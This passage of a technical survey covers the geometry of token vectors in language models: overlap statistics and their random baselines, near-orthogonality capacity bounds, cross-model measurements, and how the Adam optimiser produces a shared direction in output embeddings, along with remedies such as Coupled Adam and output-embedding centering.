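| Mean squared overlap of random directions | 0.00130 | 0.00024 |
| Welch bound on the largest overlap | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Typical largest overlap of random directions | 0.22 | 0.09 |

For n vectors in m dimensions, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is below the random value by a fraction (m − 1)/(n − 1), or roughly m/n. Starting from random directions, training could therefore lower the mean squared overlap by at most 1.5% in the smallest GPT-2 and 13% in LLaMA-2 7B.

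A trained model with a mean squared overlap near 1/m has spread its output vectors evenly over the available dimensions. This is not evidence that training arranged them better than chance would, because an untrained matrix would have almost the same mean squared overlap. A 1/m trend across models of different widths is not evidence of it either, because untrained matrices follow that trend exactly, on average.

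Departures from 1/m would be more informative. A value 1% below 1/m in the smallest GPT-2 would be hundreds of standard deviations from chance. A value far above 1/m means that the vectors lean towards certain directions or leave others nearly unused.

The variance of the squared overlaps can also distinguish arrangements with the same mean. It is zero for an equiangular tight frame, about 2/m² for random directions and about 1/m for equal bundles of identical vectors. Liu and colleagues used this variance in their toy model, where it was often lower for the vectors of frequent features than for random vectors.

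For random directions, the largest overlap is about six times the Welch bound in both models, which leaves much more room for improvement than the mean overlap does. Cai and colleagues suggest using the smallest angle between directions to test whether they are uniformly random, though unused tokens would distort that test for an output matrix.

Random vectors are also less likely to overlap by more than a given amount when they have more dimensions. In 768 dimensions, about 0.55% of random pairs overlap by more than 0.1, which is 7 million pairs for GPT-2's vocabulary. For LLaMA-2 7B, which is wider, the expected number is 0.07, so an overlap that large between any two of its tokens would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

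### Counting the dimensions in use

The mean squared overlap has a second interpretation, as a count of dimensions. The participation ratio of the eigenvalues of S is

D = (λ₁ + … + λₘ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₘ²) = n² / ‖S‖²

If k eigenvalues of S are equal and the rest are zero, D is k. Otherwise, D lies between 1 and m and indicates roughly how many dimensions the vectors use. D is one version of effective rank, because the eigenvalues of S are the squared singular values of U.

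Let q be the mean squared overlap. Since ‖S‖² = n + n(n − 1)q, we have

D = n / (1 + (n − 1)q)

When n is much larger than D, the mean squared overlap is close to 1/q, where q is the number of dimensions in effective use. For example, if 50,257 vectors are spread evenly over only 400 of 768 dimensions, their mean squared overlap is 0.0025, or 1/400.

The approximation gets worse as the width approaches the vocabulary size. A tight frame always has D = m, while random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m and a D slightly below m. Random directions give a D of about 756 out of 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and about 3,630 out of 4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B. The shortfall is larger for LLaMA-2 7B because eight random vectors per dimension still leave noticeable gaps and clusters.

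The mean squared overlap scales as 1/m whenever the number of dimensions in effective use grows in proportion to the width m, whatever determines the directions of individual token vectors. For example, if every model in a family used only half its dimensions, the mean squared overlap would be about 2/m, and doubling the width would still halve it.

In the baseline, m should be the number of dimensions the prepared rows can span, which is 512 for OPT-350m. For the smallest GPT-2 it is 767 rather than 768, because the final normalisation removes one dimension, but this changes the baseline by only about 0.1%.

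The same calculation works for single tokens. Shi and colleagues describe a quantity called feature capacity, which for vectors of length 1 is

Cᵢ = 1 / (sum of token i's squared overlaps with all tokens, including itself)

A token at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, as if it had a dimension to itself. Each of the three vectors at 120 degrees has squared overlaps of 1, 1/4 and 1/4, so its capacity is 2/3. The capacities of all tokens add up to at most m. To see why, suppose that the vectors span the whole space, so that S has an inverse. The sum of token i's squared overlaps is uᵢᵀSuᵢ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

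(uᵢᵀSuᵢ)(uᵢᵀS⁻¹uᵢ) ≥ 1

So Cᵢ is at most uᵢᵀS⁻¹uᵢ, and these terms add up to the trace of S⁻¹S, which is m.

In the smallest GPT-2, the average capacity is therefore at most 768/50,257, or about 1/65. Capacity can vary greatly between tokens, and a token with low capacity lies in a crowded part of the space. Shi and colleagues stress that capacity is purely geometric and does not establish how accurately anything can be recovered from the hidden state.

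### How a non-zero mean raises the statistic

The mean squared overlap splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared overlap = (mean overlap)² + variance of the overlaps

If the mean overlap is 0.1, the first part alone is 0.01, which is about 8 times the random value at width 768 and 41 times at width 4,096. Widening the model reduces this part only if the mean overlap also falls.

In the earlier example, random vectors share a component that makes up a tenth of their squared length. Their mean squared overlap is 0.0111 at width 768 and would be 0.0102 at width 4,096, a fall of 8%, whereas a 1/m law predicts a fall of 81%. The overlaps in such models would therefore not show a 1/m law, even though the part of each vector outside the shared component follows it.

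The participation ratio has the same weakness. At width 768, if one eigenvalue holds about a tenth of the total and the others share the rest equally, then D = 90, even though the vectors still spread evenly over the other 767 dimensions. An effective rank based on the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares would be about 546. The participation ratio is much lower because it squares the eigenvalues, which gives the largest one a lot of weight.

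GPT-2 has a much larger shared component than this. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) measured the cosines between input vectors in 13 models without subtracting the average vector. GPT-2's embeddings are tied, so its input vectors are also its output vectors. The last two columns below follow from Luisto's means and standard deviations.

| Model | Width | Mean overlap | Standard deviation | Mean squared overlap | Multiple of 1/m |
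|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.270 | 0.054 | 0.076 | 58 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 0.309 | 0.047 | 0.098 | 100 |

The wider model has the higher mean squared overlap, but the squared mean accounts for more than 96% of that value in both models. The variance is 23% lower in the wider model, close to the 25% expected if variance scales as 1/m. Two models are too few to establish this scaling, but they show that a shared component can hide it in the mean squared overlap.

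The mean can also differ sharply within a model family. Luisto found a mean overlap of 0.02 in the base version of RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, and 0.32 in the large version. Comparing the raw mean squared overlaps of these two models would mostly compare the component that the rows share within each model. If the mean and variance are reported separately, readers can see this even when the average row has not been subtracted.

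### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

Researchers often explain superposition by pointing out that a space of m dimensions has room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions. The usual argument relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For any n points and any tolerance δ between 0 and 1, the lemma guarantees a map into at most

C log(n) / δ²

dimensions, where C is a constant, that changes every squared distance between the points by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ.

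*Double-Exponential Quasi-Orthogonality* (2026) applies the lemma to n perpendicular vectors of length 1 in n dimensions, with the origin included among the points. The lemma's map into m dimensions nearly preserves the vectors' lengths and the distances between them, so the angles between them stay close to 90 degrees. For a fixed tolerance, the m needed grows only with the logarithm of n, so the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with m.

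*Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) proves that, for almost every useful tolerance δ, some sets of n points need on the order of log(n)/δ² dimensions, so the lemma cannot be improved in general by more than a constant factor. This does not directly limit the number of nearly orthogonal directions, because perpendicular vectors need not be the hardest set of points to compress.

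Random vectors give an explicit version of the result. The probability that two of them overlap by more than ε, ignoring signs, is at most 2 exp(−mε²/2). Among n vectors there are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is less than n² exp(−mε²/2). If this bound is at most 1, some arrangement must have no such pairs. So there can be at least exp(mε²/4) vectors with no two overlapping by more than ε.

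| Width | Largest overlap 0.1 | Largest overlap 0.2 | Largest overlap 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 7 | 2,200 | 32 million |
| 4,096 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁴⁰ |

These numbers are lower bounds, and the true maximum can be far higher. The bound of 7 vectors at width 768 is useless, since 768 perpendicular vectors fit. Luisto similarly warns that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma tends to give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions. The table also shows that the number of vectors depends strongly on the overlap allowed, which matters for estimates of how many features a model could hold, such as Guha's.

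Exponential growth also requires a limit that stays fixed as the width grows. If the limit is below 1/√m, the Welch bound allows at most

n ≤ m(1 − ε²) / (1 − mε²)

vectors. At width 768, a limit of 0.03 on the largest overlap allows at most 2,484 vectors, far fewer than GPT-2's vocabulary. At a limit of 0.04, the Welch bound no longer restricts the number of vectors at all.

*Double-Exponential Quasi-Orthogonality* distinguishes typicality, the fact that almost all pairs of directions are nearly orthogonal, from capacity, the number of directions that fit if every pair must be nearly orthogonal. Typicality puts no limit on n. A billion random vectors in 768 dimensions would have the same mean squared overlap as 50,257 of them, about 0.0013, although their largest overlap would be higher, at about 0.31 instead of 0.22. A measured mean squared overlap near 1/m therefore does not show how many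 more tokens or features the space could hold.

Shi and colleagues point out that a decoder may fail to recover features from the hidden state even when every overlap is small, because interference from several active features can add up. If ten active features each have a value of 1 and an overlap of 0.1 with an inactive feature, a decoder that takes inner products would compute a value of 1 for the inactive feature too.

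## Measured overlaps across widths and model families

In an untrained model of width m, the squared overlap between embedding vectors averages 1/m. Two studies have measured overlaps in many trained models. Liu and colleagues used the output matrices of four model families, and Guha used the input matrices of 45 models, many of them newer. The two studies measured the same kind of matrix only in models with tied embeddings, which use one matrix for both input and output.

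### Four families of output matrices

Liu and colleagues measured OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion and Pythia from 70 million to 12 billion. The output vectors have 512 entries in the narrowest of these models and 9,216 in the widest, OPT-66B. A 1/m law therefore predicts an 18-fold drop in mean squared overlap from one end of the range to the other. Liu and colleagues found that it does fall roughly in proportion to 1/m, but they call the data noisy and did not fit a line. There is therefore no measured exponent to compare with −1. (Their exponent of 0.91 describes how loss falls with width.)

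In the two sizes of GPT-2 that Luisto measured, the overlaps are 58 and 100 times 1/m, the value for random vectors. Liu and colleagues' procedure should give the same numbers, because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output embeddings and neither study subtracted the average row.

A third set of measurements, from *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026), agrees. The paper studies why fine-tuning sometimes fails to make a model prefer a word over its near-synonym. It reports mean squared overlaps between 0.045 and 0.097 in GPT-2 Medium, SmolLM-360M and distilgpt2 (a smaller version of GPT-2), which are at least 34 times 1/m. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, the overlaps are only 0.002 to 0.003, at most about three times 1/m. However, Pythia has separate input and output matrices, and the low values probably describe the input matrix.

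Luisto's survey also includes several model families released in 2018 or 2019, each at two or three widths. The table, calculated from Luisto's means and standard deviations, shows how the overlaps between input vectors change from each model to the next wider one. BERT, like RoBERTa, fills in missing words, and T5 turns one text into another.

| Models compared | Widths | Change in 1/m | Change in mean squared overlap | Change in variance of overlaps |
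|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 small and base | 512, 768 | −33% | −10% | −31% |
| T5 base and large | 768, 1,024 | −25% | +158% | −8% |
| GPT-2 small and Medium | 768, 1,024 | −25% | +29% | −23% |
| BERT base and large, uncased | 768, 1,024 | −25% | −52% | +3% |
| BERT base and large, cased | 768, 1,024 | −25% | +36% | +3% |
| RoBERTa base and large | 768, 1,024 | −25% | 32 times as large | 2.8 times as large |

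The mean squared overlap does not follow 1/m in any of the six comparisons. The variance, which excludes the mean overlap, follows it closely in two. Factors other than a shared direction can also disturb a 1/m trend, since the variance hardly changes with width in BERT and nearly triples in RoBERTa.

These steps in width are small, and other differences between two models can easily hide a predicted change of 25%. Liu and colleagues' data span an 18-fold range in width, which makes them a better test of the overall trend. However, they mix four model families, each with its own tokenizer and training recipe.

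### Guha's threshold in 45 models

Guha summarised each input matrix by a threshold, the mean of all overlaps plus two standard deviations. Guha described this as a heuristic for separating chance similarity from real relationships, such as those between "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Random directions have a mean overlap of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√m, so their threshold is 2/√m. The table gives the threshold for 12 of the 45 models. For tied models, the threshold also applies to the output matrix.

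| Model | Width | Tied | Guha's threshold | Random value 2/√m | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | yes | 0.360 | 0.067 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | yes | 0.260 | 0.051 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | yes | 0.210 | 0.044 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | no | 0.075 | 0.033 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8,192 | no | 0.061 | 0.022 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 2,048 | no | 0.065 | 0.044 | 1.5 |
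| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | yes | 0.282 | 0.044 | 6.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | no | 0.0645 | 0.031 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | no | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | no | 0.230 | 0.037 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,168 | no | 0.059 | 0.024 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 7,168 | no | 0.068 | 0.024 | 2.9 |

All 45 models have a higher threshold than random vectors of the same width. The closest is Phi-2, at 1.4 times the random value.

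Fourteen models have a threshold above 0.2, 31 have one below 0.1, and none fall in between. The gap looks smaller when we divide each threshold by the random value for the model's width. The lowest ratio in the high group is 3.4, and the highest in the low group is 3.1, or 4.5 if we include Llama 2 70B, which Guha treats as an exception.

The models in the high group are narrower on average, but width alone doesn't explain the split. At a width of 2,048, for example, the threshold is 0.063 for TinyLlama, 0.065 for Qwen3 30B-A3B, 0.210 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.282 for Llama 3.2 1B.

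Whether a model ties its input and output embeddings explains much more of the difference in thresholds. In Qwen2.5, the threshold drops from 0.210 at 3B to 0.075 at 7B. *Probability Signature* (2025) notes that the 3B model uses the same matrix for input and output, while the 7B model has two. Guha's threshold therefore describes the output matrix at 3B but only the input matrix at 7B. Llama 3 follows the same pattern. According to *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025), Llama 3.2 1B and 3B have tied embeddings and Llama 3.1 8B does not. Their thresholds are 0.282, 0.294 and 0.055, respectively. In Qwen3, the threshold drops from 0.208 at 4B, where the embeddings are tied, to 0.060 at 8B, where they are not.

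So the drop inside Qwen2.5 doesn't show that output vectors suddenly become more nearly orthogonal at 7 billion parameters. Guha also examined the output matrices of some untied models, and their overlaps were distributed noticeably differently from those of the input vectors. Overlaps in tied matrices were distributed like those of the output vectors. This fits with Lopardo and colleagues' finding that the tied matrix of Qwen3-4B shared far more nearest neighbours with the output matrix of Qwen3-8B than with the input matrix of Qwen3-8B.

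The two gpt-oss models are exceptions, since they are untied but belong to the high group. So are Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B, which are tied but belong to the low group. Guha does not settle what causes the split.

### From the threshold to the mean squared overlap

Guha's threshold is not a mean squared overlap, but it does put limits on one. Call the threshold T, the mean overlap μ and the standard deviation σ, so that T = μ + 2σ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

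T² = (1·μ + 2·σ)² ≤ (1² + 2²)(μ² + σ²) = 5 × mean squared overlap

The mean squared overlap is therefore at least T²/5 and, if μ is not negative, at most T². For random vectors, T²/5 equals 0.8/m, just below the true value of 1/m, so T²/5 can be a close estimate when the mean overlap is small.

For tied models, these limits apply to output vectors. The table shows the lower limits for ten of them.

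| Tied model | Width | Threshold | Mean squared overlap is at least | Multiple of 1/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 0.360 | 0.0260 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 0.260 | 0.0135 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 0.210 | 0.0088 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 0.351 | 0.0246 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 0.398 | 0.0317 | 113 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 0.090 | 0.0016 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 0.416 | 0.0345 | 22 |
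| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 0.202 | 0.0081 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 0.086 | 0.0015 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 0.074 | 0.0011 | 6 |

The three small Qwen2.5 models lie well above 1/m, as GPT-2 does. Their lower limits fall by a factor of 2.9 while the width grows by a factor of 2.3, so the models could still follow a 1/m trend, at about 20 times the level of random vectors. None of Guha, Luisto, or Prakash and Dontabhaktuni measured OPT.

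According to *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, Gemma models have tied embeddings at every size, so their thresholds always describe output vectors and tying cannot explain differences between sizes. From Gemma 3 270M to 27B, the width grows 8.4-fold and the lower limit falls 31-fold, much faster than 1/m. Nearly all of the excess comes from the two smallest models. Between 12B and 27B, the lower limit falls by 26%, close to the 29% that a 1/m law predicts. Gemma 2 does not follow this pattern. Its lower limit rises from 2B to 9B, then falls 19-fold from 9B to 27B, although the width grows by less than a third in that step.

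The oldest Gemma model in Guha's data, Gemma 7B, has a threshold of 0.999. Its mean squared overlap must be at least 0.2, more than 600 times 1/m. It uses at most five of its 3,072 dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio. A single strong shared direction could produce this low count. Guha suspects the cause is something peculiar to this model's training or architecture but did not investigate.

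### Does the threshold show how many directions fit?

Guha used the threshold to estimate how many nearly orthogonal directions a model's hidden space can hold. Guha took the threshold as a measure of ε, the largest overlap between unrelated directions that the model tolerates. For Llama 2 7B, ε is 0.0645 and the width is 4,096.

The calculation starts from a bound based on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, in which k is the number of directions:

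k ≤ exp(mε²/C)

With the proven constant C = 8, this gives about 8 directions. To see whether a better constant would help, Guha generated random vectors for many combinations of k and m, ran 1,000 trials for each combination, and recorded the lowest value of the largest overlap across those trials. The best fit was C = 3.03, which raises the estimate to 277. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens, so Guha concluded that training had produced a far better arrangement than chance allows.

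Guha then generated vectors that were optimised to keep their largest overlap small, with up to 32,000 vectors and up to 4,096 dimensions. The same formula fitted these results badly. A modified version fitted much better:

k ≤ m exp(mε²/C), with C = 1.29

A more flexible version with four fitted constants gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B, which would be enough for the vocabulary and millions of features.

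The formulas describe the largest overlap in a set of vectors, whereas the threshold is only two standard deviations above the mean overlap. Guha's own definition of near-orthogonality also requires every pair to stay within ε. If the overlaps are roughly normally distributed, about 2.3% of pairs exceed the threshold. Llama 2 7B has 512 million pairs of tokens, so about 12 million of them would violate the definition.

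Random vectors do better by this standard. If we draw 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, only about 0.004% of pairs, or 18,000, overlap by more than 0.0645 in either direction. The figure of 277 is how many random vectors we can have if no pair at all may exceed that limit. This condition is much stricter, so the figure can't be compared with a vocabulary in which millions of pairs exceed the limit. The mean squared overlap of Llama 2 7B's input vectors is at least 3.4 times the value for random vectors, so they are less evenly spread than random vectors.

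*LLaCO* (2026), which develops a diffusion language model, compares the cosines between token vectors in several pretrained models. Most pairs are nearly orthogonal. The mean cosine is between 0.016 and 0.030, and 95% to 99.9% of pairs lie within 0.1 of zero. But a typical token has at least one close neighbour. A token's largest cosine with any other token averages between 0.23 and 0.49, depending on the model, whereas the average would be about 0.065 for random vectors with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B.

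The capacity formula is still not useful even with a realistic largest overlap. Guha calculated that an ε of 0.25 would allow 2 × 10²⁰ directions at a width of 2,048, and called that bound vacuous.

Liu and colleagues drew the same distinction in a talk on their work, saying that the exponential count holds for a fixed maximum error, while their 1/m law describes the average squared overlap.

The capacity formula has two further weaknesses even if we grant that 0.0645 is the right limit:

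- The result depends heavily on which fit we choose. The version with one constant gives 2.2 billion directions for Llama 2 7B and the version with four gives 40 million, although both fit the simulated data well. Both are extrapolating far beyond the 32,000 vectors in the simulations.
- It isn't an upper bound, though Guha describes it as one. The 2,049 sets of perpendicular vectors that exist in 4,096 dimensions contain 8.4 million vectors in total, with no overlap above 1/64. For that limit, the formula with four constants allows only about 9,500. It describes what a particular optimisation procedure achieved, and much better arrangements exist.

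Guha warns that the absolute numbers are unreliable because they are so sensitive to ε, and suggests using them to compare models, but even this is doubtful. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have a width of 8,192, with thresholds of 0.100 and 0.044. The formula gives the first about 8 × 10¹⁵ directions and the second 44 million. The model whose tokens overlap more gets nearly 200 million times the capacity. This makes sense only if the overlap reflects a tolerance for interference, but it could equally come from a shared direction or from clusters of related tokens.

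### What the two studies imply about width

Within the low group, Guha found that wider models tend to have lower thresholds, and suggested that larger models may trade capacity for tighter orthogonality. But random vectors also have lower thresholds at greater widths, so some decline is expected even without such a trade-off.

If we fit a power law to the 31 models in the low group of Guha's data, doubling the width lowers the threshold by about 6%, or 9% without Llama 2 70B, compared with 29% for random vectors. The wider models in this group therefore tend to have more overlap relative to chance. Within the Llama 3.1 family, for example, the threshold is 1.8 times the random value at 8B, 2.0 times at 70B and 3.1 times at 405B.

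This means the 1/m trend that Liu and colleagues reported can't be assumed to hold for every matrix of token vectors. It doesn't refute the trend, because 28 of the 31 models are untied and Guha's thresholds for them describe only input vectors.

Thresholds also vary widely between models of the same width. Among the seven models in the low group with a width of 5,120, they range from 0.053 for Qwen2.5 14B to 0.075 for Mistral Small 3.2. That 43% difference is bigger than the change we would expect from doubling the width, even under a 1/m law.

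Training settings could explain some of this variation. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models under controlled conditions and measured the effective rank of their output matrices. Among the smallest models, those with similar loss had effective ranks from 10% to 80% of the maximum. The researchers recommend comparing such measures only between models with matched training settings. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Guha could do this, because they used models that others had already trained.

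The evidence for a link between width and overlap is therefore uneven. Overlap falls roughly as 1/m across four families of output matrices, but individual models depart widely from this trend. Neither study shows that training spreads token vectors more evenly than chance would.

All of these measurements come from open-weight models. It is unknown whether the trend holds for the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because the companies have not published those models' output matrices. Luisto lists even the widths of GPT-4, Claude 1 and 2, and Gemini Ultra as undisclosed.

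## Why trained vectors lean in a shared direction

Luisto measured an average overlap of 0.27 between pairs of output vectors in the smallest GPT-2, whereas random directions would average zero. A clearly positive average is the most common way trained vectors differ from random ones. It means the vectors lean towards the direction of their average, as if someone had added the same vector to all of them. Researchers call this anisotropy, although some use the word for any uneven spread over the dimensions.

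### How one training step moves the vectors

Suppose the hidden state is h and the model gives token i the probability pᵢ. Let yᵢ be 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for every other token. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output vector wᵢ is

(pᵢ − yᵢ) h

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) derives the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ using the chain rule. The loss changes with the logit zᵢ at the rate pᵢ − yᵢ, and the logit changes with wᵢ at the rate h, so the gradient is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h.

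With plain gradient descent, the correct token's vector moves towards h, and all the others move away from h in proportion to their predicted probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% and the first is correct, their vectors move by 0.33h, −0.24h and −0.09h, times the learning rate.

A rare token is almost never the correct next token, so nearly all updates to its output vector point away from the current hidden state. Each of these updates is tiny because the model gives the token a low probability, but the vector is updated at every position in the training text. If the hidden states share a component, these updates all contain the opposite component and the vectors of rare tokens drift in the same direction, whereas the updates would largely cancel if the hidden states pointed equally in all directions. Most tokens in the vocabulary are rare, so this drift affects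 most of the output matrix.

### From a narrow cone to a displaced cloud

*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) described the effect in an English-to-German translation transformer with tied embeddings. Almost all pairs of token vectors had a positive cosine, and in a two-dimensional projection the vectors filled a narrow cone. The vectors of word2vec, an older method for learning word meanings, spread out around the origin instead.

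Gao and colleagues also worked out when the vector of a token that never occurs grows without limit. Suppose all other parameters are fixed and some direction v has a negative inner product with every hidden state. Moving the token's vector further along v then always lowers the loss, so the ideal vector is infinitely long. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region that contains them all, does not contain the origin. For example, the hidden states (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1) all have a negative inner product with (−1, 0), so an unused token's vector can keep moving in that direction. Adding a hidden state at (−1, 0) brings the origin into the hull, and no direction then has a negative inner product with all four.

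They argue that layer normalisation makes the condition very likely to hold in practice. Rare tokens should behave much like unused ones, because nearly the same hidden states push on each of them.

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues added the average cosine between token vectors to the loss, which penalises the shared direction. This lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 2.0 points on a standard language-modelling dataset and raised translation scores by about one point. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the vectors can still degenerate under certain conditions despite the penalty.

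By 2021, researchers had replaced the cone with a simpler picture. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk recount that the vectors form a nearly even cloud whose centre has moved away from the origin, so the cloud looks like a cone when viewed from there. At the time, researchers explained this shift by the "common enemy effect", in which every training step pushes the vectors of all the wrong tokens in the same direction.

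### What the Adam optimiser adds

That explanation leaves out the correct token. The probabilities pᵢ add up to 1, and so do the yᵢ, so the gradients of all the output vectors add up to zero. In the example above, 0.33 − 0.24 − 0.09 = 0. So plain gradient descent (SGD) cannot move the average output vector, however strongly it pushes the rare tokens. SGD with momentum can't move it either, because it adds up past gradients.

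Most language models train with a different optimiser, Adam, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trace the shift to it. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient (the first moment) and of its squared gradient (the second moment). Its update is

−η × (average gradient) / (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. The division gives parameters with small gradients larger steps than they would otherwise get. For output vectors, the second moment is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. Straight-line fits in several models had an average R² of 0.85. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam therefore scales up its gradients about 100 times as much.

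With unequal scaling, the updates no longer cancel. Suppose the third token in the example is so rare that Adam scales its update ten times as much as the other two. The updates become 0.33h, −0.24h and −0.9h. They add up to −0.81h, so the average vector moves away from h.

Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, gives an exact formula for the movement. In each step, coordinate k of the average vector changes by

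−η Cov(dᵢₖ, Mᵢₖ)

Here Mᵢₖ is the momentum of token i in that coordinate, dᵢₖ is the factor by which the optimiser scales it, and the covariance runs over the vocabulary. If all tokens have the same factor, the covariance is zero and the average does not change.

Kar tested twelve optimisers on a small classifier with 512 classes, 128 of which never occurred. SGD, Shampoo and Muon kept the average vector fixed up to rounding error, while Adam, Adafactor and Lion moved it. Muon is now commonly used for the hidden layers of language models, but usually not for the output matrix. According to *MuonIO* (2026), the original recipe and many implementations train that matrix with AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. The Adam explanation therefore still applies to many models trained with Muon. *MuonIO* proposes an alternative for the output matrix that scales each row separately, so by Kar's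 formula it could also move the average.

### Changing only the optimiser

Changing only the optimiser would help distinguish the two explanations. If the pushes on rare tokens are enough alone, the shift should appear under any optimiser, because the softmax and the token frequencies stay the same. If Adam's unequal scaling is responsible, the shift should vanish once every token gets the same scaling.

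Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk built Coupled Adam for this purpose, an optimiser that replaces each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary. They used it only for the embeddings and trained the rest of the model with standard Adam. The table compares three ways of training the tied embeddings of a model with 125 million parameters on 20 billion tokens.

| | Adam | Coupled Adam | SGD with momentum |
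|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the average vector | 2.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| The same, relative to the vectors' average length | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Isotropy (1 = even spread around the origin) | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with human ratings of word similarity (maximum 100) | 5 | 57 | 54 |
| Test loss | 3.03 | 2.97 | 3.00 |

Equal scaling removes almost all of the shift, as the Adam explanation predicts. Token frequencies still matter because they make Adam's scaling unequal. The shift also grows with training, as expected if the drift accumulates. With standard Adam, the relative length of the average vector was 0.67 in models trained on 5 billion tokens, 0.75 at 10 billion and 0.82 at 20 billion.

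Kulkarni and colleagues mention a third proposal, that anisotropy is inherent to the transformer architecture. These experiments give it little support for output vectors, since all three runs used the same architecture.

Coupled Adam removes the shared direction less completely in larger models. With 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion training tokens, the relative length of the average vector was 0.41 under standard Adam and 0.14 under Coupled Adam. The output gradients cannot account for this remainder, because they add up to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the cause is the tied embeddings, which also receive gradients from the input side, but they did not test this.

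The loss changed far less than the geometry. In the same 2.6-billion-parameter model, the loss was 2.131 with Adam and 2.129 with Coupled Adam, in a single run of each. With a quarter as much training data, Coupled Adam was slightly worse, at 2.273 against 2.257. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the shift on the loss, because Coupled Adam also alters how fast each token's vector changes during training.

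Kar separates two effects of Adam. It moves the average vector, and it can also give rare tokens too little probability. Subtracting the average does not correct the second effect. Kar trained a small language model on artificial text, so the correct probabilities were known. The setting β₂ controls how quickly Adam discounts past squared gradients. The last column converts Kar's average log ratios into percentages.

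| Optimiser | Average logit after training | Probability given to rare tokens, relative to their frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.0 | 80% |
| Coupled Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 0.0 | 84% |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.95 | −5.3 | 87% |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | −8.5 | 94% |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | −46.8 | 7% |

Kar attributes SGD's underestimation of rare tokens to incomplete training, so differences of that size mean little. AMSGrad (a variant of Adam) and Adam with the longer memory both shifted the average logit well away from zero but underestimated rare tokens no more than SGD did. The shift and the underestimation are therefore separate problems, at least in this small model.

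### When a large average vector destabilises training

Let w̄ be the average output vector. The average logit is then w̄ · h, so if w̄ grows long and the hidden states align with it, all the logits move far from zero together. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference to the predictions, but computers round. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives the example of eleven tokens, one with a logit of 128.5 and ten with 128. The first token should get a probability of 14.2%. But between 128 and 256, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, can represent only whole numbers, so it rounds 128.5 to 128 and the probability falls to 9.1%. It would store logits of 0.5 and 0 exactly.

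Such errors can make the loss diverge late in training. Stollenwerk and colleagues propose two ways to keep the average vector near zero. The first, μ-centering, subtracts w̄ from every output vector after each training step. The other, μ-loss, adds the penalty λ‖w̄‖² to the loss, with λ = 0.0001 by default. They compared these with weight decay and two other existing methods:

- z-loss adds the penalty λ(log Z)², where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all logits.
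- Soft-capping replaces each logit z with 30 tanh(z/30), which always lies between −30 and 30.

Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters, each on 13.1 billion tokens of web text. Small models rarely diverge at normal learning rates, so the team used seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, as earlier work had done to reproduce instabilities seen in large models. Combining these rates with five model sizes, tied and untied embeddings, and six variants, including an unmodified baseline, gave 420 runs.

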